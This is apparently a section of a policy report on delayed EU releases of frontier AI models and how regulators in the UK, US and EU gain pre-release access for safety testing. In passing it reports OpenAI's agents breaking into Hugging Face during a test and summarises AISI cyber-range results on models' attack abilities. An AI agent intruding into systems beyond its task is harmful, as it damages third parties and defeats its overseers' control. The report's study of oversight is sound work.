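Most of the Commission's powers over a model depend on its developer offering it in the EU. Developers usually release new models in the EU and the United States at the same time, but they have delayed some in the EU by weeks or months and kept others out altogether.

### How often releases are late

The most systematic count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

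The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available at the time. GovAI ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and found that the UK never had to wait for the top model. The EU waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in the US in March 2024, but European software developers could use the model through the API from the first day. Under the current rules, API access is enough to place a model on the market, so a late consumer app doesn't necessarily postpone a model developer's duties.

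Delays also became less common over the eight years. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become more commercial, with compliance staff and a stronger reason to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

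The count gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. The researchers inferred the causes of delays from public sources, and the report did not go through formal peer review. It also covers models but not all the products built on them. This matters for the autumn of 2026, when several new AI assistants were unavailable in Europe even though at least one of them ran on a model Europeans could already use.

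Better data on the delays may come from companies' public summaries of training content. Some now give the date the company placed a model on the market, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an analysis by the Dublin research group AIAL. Researchers could compare those dates with American launch dates, although the missing summaries would leave gaps.

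### Data protection law

The GovAI dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text products.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, which can include public posts on social media. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that personal data can become part of a model's parameters and then be impossible to remove selectively. A company that trains a model before consulting the regulator may therefore be unable to correct it easily.

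In 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT over GDPR concerns, and it later fined OpenAI €15 million. Google released its chatbot Bard in the US and the UK in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until almost four months later, after the Irish Data Protection Commission had asked for more information about privacy. The UK had kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, so the wording of the law cannot fully explain why British users got Bard first. GovAI attributes the broader gap between the UK and the EU to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply.

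Meta's products show how a dispute over training data can affect later releases. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. A month after the request, Meta announced that it would withhold its new multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the region, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" and did not name a law.

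When Meta published Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence withheld rights to the multimodal models from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but let end users in Europe use products that contained the models. So a French start-up could not build on the models, but its customers could buy an American competitor's product that did. The same terms might not meet the Commission's guidelines today, which require an exclusion to cover integration into products meant for the EU as well.

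Meta AI reached 41 European countries in March 2025, about nine months after the pause. The launch date alone understates the delay, because Meta AI at first handled only text queries, in six languages. Engadget reports that Meta hoped to reach "parity with the US" over time. ChatGPT was also available in Europe before some of its features were. The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe* reports that live video and screen sharing reached the EU after an American launch the previous December.

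The EU may ease some of these rules. In July, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was considering a separate omnibus law to make data rules more workable for AI developers. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, which Markeviciute noted could create a new barrier if applied too rigidly.

### Competition law

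The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest digital platforms, among other things, to let competitors' products work with their own. This can require Apple to open parts of the iPhone that it would prefer to keep closed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Apple cited "regulatory uncertainties" arising from the DMA when it delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024.

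Apple made a similar decision in September 2026. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that the new assistant, Siri AI, would "initially" be unavailable in the EU on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. It was still largely missing there in mid-October, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). Apple said it was looking for a way to preserve users' privacy and security, but the exact reasons for the delay are not public.

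The places and devices Apple excluded suggest that the DMA was the cause. Apple did not exclude the UK, so the GDPR is an unlikely cause. Apple also left Macs off its list of affected devices, and the DMA applies to its iPhone and iPad software but not to its Mac software. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Ben Wood, an analyst at CCS Insight, told ITPro that the closed design of parts of Apple's platforms, such as its private cloud for AI, does not comply with EU rules.

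Taylor Wessing asked whether companies might also have strategic reasons for such delays. A company that disagrees with a rule can withhold a popular product and let its customers complain to the regulator. Wood said that Apple had lobbied the EU for months with little progress, which would fit either a bargaining tactic or a real engineering problem. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, so a company's explanation is only weak evidence of what caused a delay.

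### Security restrictions and government orders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public everywhere for security reasons, so European law does not explain the restrictions on it. GovAI also lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research, among the models released only to selected users in early 2026.

A security restriction can apply equally in every country. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it blocked the most advanced hacking functions for both business partners and paying subscribers, as Constantin reported. But some programmes start in one country. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a plan that gives academic laboratories free accounts, with possible access to GPT-Rosalind, opened in October to American universities only. OpenAI gives no reason in the notes, and a security concern would not obviously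 explain why a laboratory in Heidelberg could not apply and pass the same checks.

Government orders can cut off a model that Europeans already use. The US order of June 2026 made Anthropic's two newest models unavailable for 18 days. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That conclusion is reasonable for the first half of 2026, but it is based on a single order and a few restricted programmes.

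Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but anyone could still download the model itself, as CEPS points out. A ban can stop a company from offering a service, but it does little about copies of a model already in circulation.

### Computing capacity and data residency

In nine of the 68 cases, GovAI attributes the delay or non-release mainly to causes other than regulation, such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

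Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that OpenAI had stopped selling one of its most expensive plans soon after launching GPT-6 Astra because it could not keep up with demand. It resumed sales almost three weeks later. A company that is short of chips has a reason to launch in fewer countries, although this pause was not aimed at Europe.

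Some European organisations also faced data residency requirements, which oblige them to keep data within a particular territory. On 11 September Microsoft's Foundry service offered Astra in 26 regions, including France and Germany, but the European regions offered only a "global deployment", which lets Microsoft process a customer's data in any of its regions worldwide. All six deployments that kept data within a defined zone were in the US. A German hospital that had to process patient data inside the EU therefore could not use Astra there, even though the model was legally and commercially available in Germany.

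### Whether the AI Act caused any of these delays

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented a release. Figueiredo (2026) reported this finding in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, along with the researchers' caution about the period studied. The Act's duties for models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them during that time.

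On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations, but excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a minor technology site, dates the European launch to 2 December, 64 days later. *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (dpa-AFX, 2026) confirms the expansion.

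Dots are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already supplying in Europe, so holding them back could not have spared OpenAI the AI Act's duties for the model. The Act also does not apply in the UK or Switzerland. Privacy law is a more likely explanation, because the announcement did not exclude European business accounts, where the customer usually takes on much of the responsibility for personal data. Limited capacity is another, since OpenAI did not count the use of dots towards subscribers' limits for the first month.

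| Release | Delay in the EU | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Almost four months | Data protection |
| Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | 71 days | Not established |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2, 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | Data protection, on the available evidence |
| Meta AI, 2025 | About nine months after the pause | Data protection |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Three months until ENISA had access | Security restriction, US order and slow negotiations |
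| Siri AI, 2026 | Still largely missing in mid-October | Probably the DMA |
| Dots, 2026 | 64 days for Pro subscribers | Data protection or capacity |

No developer in these cases publicly named the AI Act as its main reason. Companies do cite the Act in more general complaints, and Markeviciute lists it with the DMA and data protection law among the explanations they give most often. The Act may also add to the uncertainty they mention. But anyone who blames a particular delay on the Act should be able to say which of its duties the developer avoided by waiting.

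### When a delay pays

A simple calculation shows how strong a reason the AI Act's fines give a company to wait. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, 20% of it in the EU, and a new model would add 10% to its EU revenue. A three-month delay then costs:

$50 billion × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = $250 million

The maximum fine under the Act, at 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion. Leaving compliance costs aside, the delay pays if it lowers the chance of that fine by more than:

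$250 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 17 percentage points

A company that puts its chance of a maximum fine at 10% could not gain enough from waiting, even if the delay removed the risk completely. The Commission had not fined any provider under these rules by 4 December 2026, so few companies can have expected even a 17% chance of a maximum fine. The case for delay is weaker still if the fine is smaller. For delay to be worthwhile, it would have to lower the probability of a $300 million fine by 83 points.

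Waiting reduces the risk of a fine only if the company uses the three months to finish its risk assessment, repair its safeguards or ask the AI Office what the office expects. The duties still apply once the model enters the EU market.

#### If customers leave

The calculation so far assumes that European customers wait for the release. Some may cancel their existing subscriptions and switch to a competitor. The next table assumes that those who leave stay away for a year.

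| Share of existing EU revenue lost | Extra loss | Total cost of the delay | Necessary fall in the chance of a maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $250 million | 17 points |
| 2% | $200 million | $450 million | 30 points |
| 5% | $500 million | $750 million | 50 points |
| 12.5% | $1.25 billion | $1.5 billion | 100 points |

If the company loses more than 12.5% of its EU revenue, no reduction in the chance of the fine would make the delay worthwhile. Competition of this kind is plausible. Faisal reports that OpenAI brought dots to European consumers before the rival assistants, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet, reached them, although Meta had launched Muse elsewhere 85 days earlier. That December, dots was the obvious choice among the three for Europeans who wanted an always-on assistant.

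#### If the delay costs less

A company that waits loses less than the revenue it forgoes, because it also avoids the cost of running the model. If earning each dollar costs 40 cents, the three-month delay costs $150 million and becomes worthwhile at 10 percentage points. A company with too few chips may lose almost nothing, since it can use them to serve customers elsewhere.

The result is very different for a restricted release. Suppose European partners would pay only $15 million for access during the three months. Excluding them would make financial sense if it lowered the chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point. The AI Act therefore gives developers little reason to delay a popular consumer product, but it may give them good reason to leave Europeans out of a small trial. Anthropic's Mythos was such a case, although there is no evidence that the company made this calculation.

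Fines under other EU laws can be higher. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or $2 billion in this example, which lowers the threshold from 17 to 12.5 points. The DMA allows up to 10%, or $5 billion, which lowers the threshold to 5 points for companies it covers. This fits the evidence that data protection and competition law have caused more delays than the AI Act, although authorities have also had longer to enforce the GDPR.

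### What the delay changes for Europe

A late release does not keep a model's effects out of Europe, and it changes who can prepare for them.

#### Harm crosses borders

A criminal can use a model in one country to attack a computer in another, whether or not the developer sells the model in the victim's country. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any customer using them.

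Other developers may also publish models with similar abilities. CEPS estimated in June 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lag about six months behind the best closed ones. It cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard. That ranking reflects which answers users prefer, so it is weak evidence of hacking ability. But CEPS also reports that AI agents' success rates on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. If the capabilities spread that quickly, a European attacker may soon have a comparable model wherever the original developer sells its own.

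Keeping a model out of Europe protects people from harms that depend on ordinary use there. For example, an assistant that gives bad medical advice in German cannot mislead German patients who have no access to it. The protection is weakest against cyberattacks.

#### Defenders may lack a tool

Europeans benefit when American companies fix their own software, but nobody in an American programme is likely to examine a small Portuguese supplier's patient records software or how a Polish water company connected its pumps to the internet. European defenders need to do that work themselves, and they are at a disadvantage if attackers get a strong model first.

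CEPS made a related criticism of Project Glasswing's focus on large companies. It argued that a head start for defenders helps only if it reaches organisations that could not otherwise afford it. This problem also exists inside the US, where a rural hospital had no more access to Mythos Preview in April than a hospital in Europe.

The disadvantage is smaller for models on general sale. No public release came late to the EU in the first five months of 2026, so European security teams could use the same commercial models as most of their American colleagues. But they lacked the few restricted models with the strongest hacking abilities. If competitors are only months behind, as Anthropic expected, a defender who waits three months for one of these models could lose much of the time they would have had to use it before attackers have an equivalent.

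#### Europe can learn from earlier use elsewhere

A delay gives European regulators and customers time to see how a product behaves. American users of OpenAI's dots agents had two months to find out whether the agents made unwanted purchases or misused their passwords. When the company brought dots to Europe, it was also introducing a view in which users can follow the agents' tasks and stop them, according to dpa-AFX. European subscribers could start with a control the first American users apparently lacked.

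How much Europe learns during the delay depends on how many people use the product and what they can publish. Millions of ordinary users soon find the common faults. A restricted release reveals much less, because the partners are few, their findings may be confidential and the flaws they discover are dangerous to describe. The developer also does not have to report incidents to the AI Office if the Act does not cover the model, so officials may have to rely on news reports or what the company volunteers.

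American experience with a model will also leave some problems undiscovered. It cannot show, for example, how the model handles Estonian or whether European workers would accept an employer's use of it. Waiting helps most with general faults that become obvious quickly, but Europe goes without the product in the meantime.

#### The regulator has least hold while the model is absent

The Commission's strongest threat, restricting a model's sale in the EU, means little to a developer that is not selling the model there. The company in the earlier example still earns $10 billion a year in Europe from other products, but the Commission cannot use that revenue as leverage over a model the company does not sell there unless the company has broken a duty that already applies.

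*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites an argument by Yew and colleagues that firms are likely to exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to avoid its requirements while still serving European customers. This is a prediction, and the Commission's guidelines block some ways of doing it. Showing that the scope creates this opportunity is easier than showing that a developer has chosen where to release a model because of it.

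By the time a developer releases a model in the EU, people elsewhere may have been using it for months. The AI Office therefore gains legal authority after the point when early information would have been most useful.

### Regulatory flight and the Brussels effect

Critics of EU regulation argue that strict rules drive products away. Fortune (2025) blamed the region's "stringent legal landscape" for the absence of OpenAI's video tool Sora from the EU and the UK, and for earlier delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. The competing claim, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", is that companies adopt EU rules worldwide because complying everywhere is cheaper than maintaining a separate European product.

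The size of the EU market makes the Brussels effect plausible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, argues that companies would be more likely to follow EU rules worldwide than British ones, and that they might leave the smaller British market if the UK imposed extra requirements. This argument is based on incentives and does not measure what companies have done. The EU has a larger market and stricter enforcement than the UK, and GovAI's figures show more delays there, so market size has not been enough to guarantee prompt releases.

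#### Evidence on products

There is limited evidence that companies are leaving the EU. About nine in ten releases in the GovAI data reached the EU on time, and delays became less common as the AI Act approached. Many of the others arrived later, as Bard and Meta AI did. Meta's multimodal Llama models are the clearest example of a developer withholding a model itself, but Meta still allowed Europeans to use products built on them.

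A company can launch everywhere on the same day and still give European users better protection than others, so prompt releases do not prove the Brussels effect either. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes such a case in Brazil, whose data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. The Brazilian regulator noticed that Meta required Brazilians, but not EU users, to go through eight steps to reach the form for objecting to the use of their data. If a similar law did not lead Meta to give Brazilians the same access to the form, the GDPR alone was unlikely to make it do so in countries with weaker rules.

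The same paper suggests that companies subject to several laws may adopt a combination of the strictest requirements, but that a country's influence depends on its market and its penalties. Influence also depends on the technology. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, because a second large training run would be very expensive. If it removes certain personal data from the training set to comply with EU rules, users everywhere get the resulting model. But it can block access in one country, or switch off a feature or change a privacy form there, at little cost.

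The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for training and safety testing, and weakest for availability. The Code of Practice fits this expectation, because a signatory's framework describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models, and customers elsewhere benefit if it repairs a flaw found while testing a model for the EU. Readers outside Europe can also read the public summaries of training content, although AIAL found 20 of them missing on the day enforcement began and noted that most providers did not say which version of a common web dataset they had used. Meta showed the limit of the effect when it trained Llama its own way and excluded European developers.

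#### Evidence on laws

The Brussels effect can also work through governments that copy EU rules. Brazil, for example, modeled its data protection law on the GDPR. For advanced AI, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with the AI Act and companies' own safety frameworks, and finds a partial consensus. Governments still disagree about definitions and scope, and California's law, unlike the AI Act, mentions internal use. CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing each other, which makes it difficult to credit Brussels with the consensus. A state legislature may have borrowed an idea from the industry, or the industry may have adopted it before the EU did.

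Influence also runs in the other direction. CEPA, another American think tank, used the phrase "Washington effect" when describing growing support in Europe for pausing parts of the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called the rules "confusing" without common standards. The EU later postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but kept the duties for general-purpose models. Delays and non-releases strengthen the case for such changes. Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, asking policymakers to consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules.

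## How regulators get to see models before release

The AI Office can demand deep access to a model once the AI Act covers it, usually after its release in Europe. Officials in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested several advanced models before that point, although neither country has a national law requiring developers to submit them.

### British tests of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body backed by the British government, needs developers' consent to test their models. It cannot demand a model, fine a company or postpone a launch, but Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it has typically tested models before their public release.

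When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI found it a step up from earlier models in a field that was already advancing quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes a second round of results from May. AISI had run a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) on its two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a long attack. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

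The second round is a good argument for continuing access. The model had the same name but outperformed the version AISI had tested a month earlier, so a single test before launch would have missed the improvement.

AISI also estimated that models' abilities on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. At the faster rate, abilities would slightly more than double in the 156 days between the Mythos announcement and the Commission's confirmation that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded this trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions.

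For this estimate, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to make models comparable, and it acknowledged that recent models might do much better with more. In other experiments it allowed up to 100 million.

### Why the UK tested Mythos before the EU

The lack of a statute probably helped the UK get access to models before release. AISI only does research, so its findings cannot lead to a fine, whereas the AI Office supervises the companies whose models it would test. Supplying a model to a British body also does not place it on the EU market, so Anthropic had no reason to worry about triggering the AI Act.

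AISI was also ready, with staff, test networks and an established relationship with Anthropic, whose earlier models it had tested. In May the Commission was still deciding which EU body would receive such a model, and the EU had no secure environment to run one in. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that any of this influenced its decision, but preparation was probably the most important factor, because ENISA later received access without any change to the AI Act.

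British access to models before release became less certain in September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test before release, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. British officials saw it as part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies, but OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week.

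Later that month, according to Kelly, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that Washington reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC also blames the White House for AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not explained the exclusion at the time.

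AISI had no legal remedy when it lost access, but the Commission might have had one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is on general sale. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could probably demand access to both versions under Article 92, but only after release.

### The US federal review

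President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process for measuring hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

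Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) places the 30-day period before public release, but the order's wording places it before even a restricted release. If the review had existed in April, Anthropic could have used it to let officials examine Mythos Preview before Project Glasswing's members received it.

The order also lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. A European hospital's chance of joining a restricted release could therefore depend partly on officials in Washington, whose stated aim is to protect American systems.

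The order expressly does not authorise a licensing or preclearance requirement, and Prairie Public notes that binding rules would have to come from Congress. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump cancelled the planned signing in May because he feared the order would weaken American companies' lead over China. The final version cut the period to 30 days.

The US government has also put pressure on developers outside this framework. In June, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review after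 the Commerce Department's action in June.

The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August, but the White House had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, as Constantin reported. Without seeing the standards, outsiders cannot tell how demanding that review was.

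Developers also have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that this promise is voluntary too.

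### State laws on internal use and audits

American states have imposed binding duties on developers, mostly reporting requirements. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

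California can therefore learn about a risk posed by a model that no customer has used. But it receives the company's own summary, and SB 53 gives it no right to test the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 focuses on independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures. This is useful where a regulator would otherwise have only the company's word, but a company can pass an audit even if its procedures are not strict enough.

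| Arrangement | Legal basis | Timing | Depth of access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Developer's consent | Usually before public release | Use of the model, sometimes including later versions | None |
| US federal review | Executive order and developer's consent | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Use of the model, on confidential terms | None under the framework, but a separate order blocked two models |
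| US state laws | Binding statutes | During internal use or after an incident, depending on the state | Written reports or audits | No approval stage |
| EU AI Act | Binding regulation | Notice during training, evaluation mostly after EU release | Up to the model's weights and internal systems | Can restrict supply in the EU |

The EU has the strongest powers in this comparison, but it can't use most of them until late. The proposals for Europe are meant to give it earlier access to models or make better use of its existing powers.

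### EU safety teams inside laboratories

Hungary made the most far-reaching proposal in an informal discussion paper in October 2026, calling for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the experts could take part during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* adds that the plan would make independent evaluators mandatory in advanced laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for outside experts during development, but Tanács argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

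Under existing law, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model that the AI Act covers, but it cannot station a permanent team in a laboratory or halt a training run. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to give it those powers.

Most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry. The EU could require developers to host an EU team if they want to sell any advanced model in Europe. A developer that earns $10 billion a year there would have a strong reason to agree, but one with no European business could refuse. The US government could also forbid access, as it did in June.

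This proposal carries a greater security risk than any of the others because the team would work close to unreleased models and lists of unpatched software flaws, which would make its members obvious targets for spies. Hungary wants evaluators to be vetted and security-cleared in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. That would reduce the risk from malicious insiders but would not protect a careless evaluator's account.

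The same paper proposes a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model. The network would be much easier to set up, because governments could exchange warnings without receiving the model.

### Checking what developers claim

In a letter before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Civil society groups made a similar request in November's open letter.

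Existing law mostly allows regulators to see models before release. The AI Office can request records for a model covered by the Act and evaluate the model if the records are not enough. The office mainly lacks staff, computing power and a secure place to work.

A claim about training compute is fairly easy to check. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and says it trained the model on 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed in the earlier worked example, that run would take about nine days. If the company's cloud bills or electricity records show that the chips ran for six weeks, the true figure is probably closer to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or separate experiments, but the AI Office would know to ask about the extra chip time.

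Test results are harder to verify. The Office can repeat a developer's test to check the score, but even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to make results meaningful outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford University, said evaluations are less accurate for several interacting agents than for a single model. An EU testing team would need to develop better methods as well as repeat existing tests.

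Foreign developers must cooperate only if their models are on the EU market, so better EU capacity would do little to help regulators see models before release. It would also create a new store of sensitive files and possibly model weights, which the EU would have to protect at least as well as the developers protect their own.

### Sharing tests between institutes

Commission President von der Leyen plans to cooperate with Canada and other countries on testing models, warning each other early and keeping AI secure, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. For example, AISI could share the results of any pre-release tests with the AI Office, or the two could run such tests together.

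The AI Office has already joined an international testing exercise, so it needs no new power to cooperate. The obstacle is probably the terms on which developers grant access. They give models to Britain's AISI voluntarily, and a company could refuse to let it share findings with a regulator that can impose fines. The AI Act cannot override AISI's confidentiality agreement with that company.

A useful compromise would be for AISI to share its methods freely with the AI Office, but its results only with the developer's permission or in an emergency. Once the AI Office had access to the model, it could run the same cyber ranges as AISI, saving months of preparation. Sharing a finding is also less risky than giving another institution the model, although details of an unrepaired flaw would need the same protection wherever they were stored.

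### A rule on internal deployment

The AI Act does not clearly cover models that a company uses only in-house. Legal commentators have drawn more attention to this gap than governments have, and California's law offers one way to close it. The EU could amend the Act to require companies to notify the AI Office and send it a short risk assessment when they have used a model routinely in-house for months or used it to build other models.

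The Commission's guidelines could clarify doubtful cases but could not create such a duty. Legislators would have to decide which companies the duty covered. Companies could easily avoid a rule based on where staff use the model by blocking access from their European offices. A rule for every company that already sells a systemic-risk model in the EU would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wherever they kept their newest models, but it would miss a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

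An announcement by Anthropic shows what such a report might contain. According to Newsbomb, the company disclosed around the end of November that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the equations behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to protect data against future quantum computers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* describes the flaws in the standards as theoretical. European authorities would want to know about such a result before the public does, whether or not the company planned to sell the model in Europe.

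A summary of this kind is much less dangerous to hold than the model itself, so a reporting rule would give officials earlier warning with less security risk than Hungary's plan. But it would also give them less evidence, because the company would write the summary.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate models before release to check whether they worked as intended. The November open letter asked the European Council to support the idea.

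Carney's proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. A body with similar powers could agree common tests and warn governments, but it could not make a developer submit a model for testing. Compulsory testing would need a treaty or matching national laws. The AI Act does not prevent the EU from joining such a body, but sharing developers' confidential information with it would require clear legal safeguards.

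The board's power would depend on American participation, because most of the relevant developers are American. Without it, members could require tests only as a condition for selling models in their own markets. Members would also have to agree on where to test the models. Sending a model to every member would create many places where it could be stolen, while a single shared laboratory would be easier to guard but a more valuable target.

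On 3 December Solomon said the board had become more urgent but did not directly answer whether it would be set up, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports.

### The Commission's position

In her September State of the Union address, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). "Pacing" means slowing development so that safety work can keep up. The Commission cannot order such a slowdown under the AI Act, and it does not appear to have proposed mandatory testing before release since the speech.

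Its main effort has been diplomatic. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Germany, Ireland and Finland, called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reached certain capabilities. The same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

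The Commission renewed its push for a global agreement in November, after the US midterm elections. According to Uuk, who summarises a Financial Times report, Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The UK may help, because its government wants to focus its G20 presidency mainly on global standards for advanced AI.

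EU digital ministers discussed the matter on 1 December. Tanács wanted the EU to take a common position and promote an international agreement. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the view of "some regions" that AI safety was their business and not Europe's. Virkkunen stressed the need for stronger cybersecurity and closer coordination between governments and industry. An international agreement could give Europe earlier access than the Act does, but negotiating one may take years. The Commission could build its own testing capacity in the meantime.

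### Objections to earlier access

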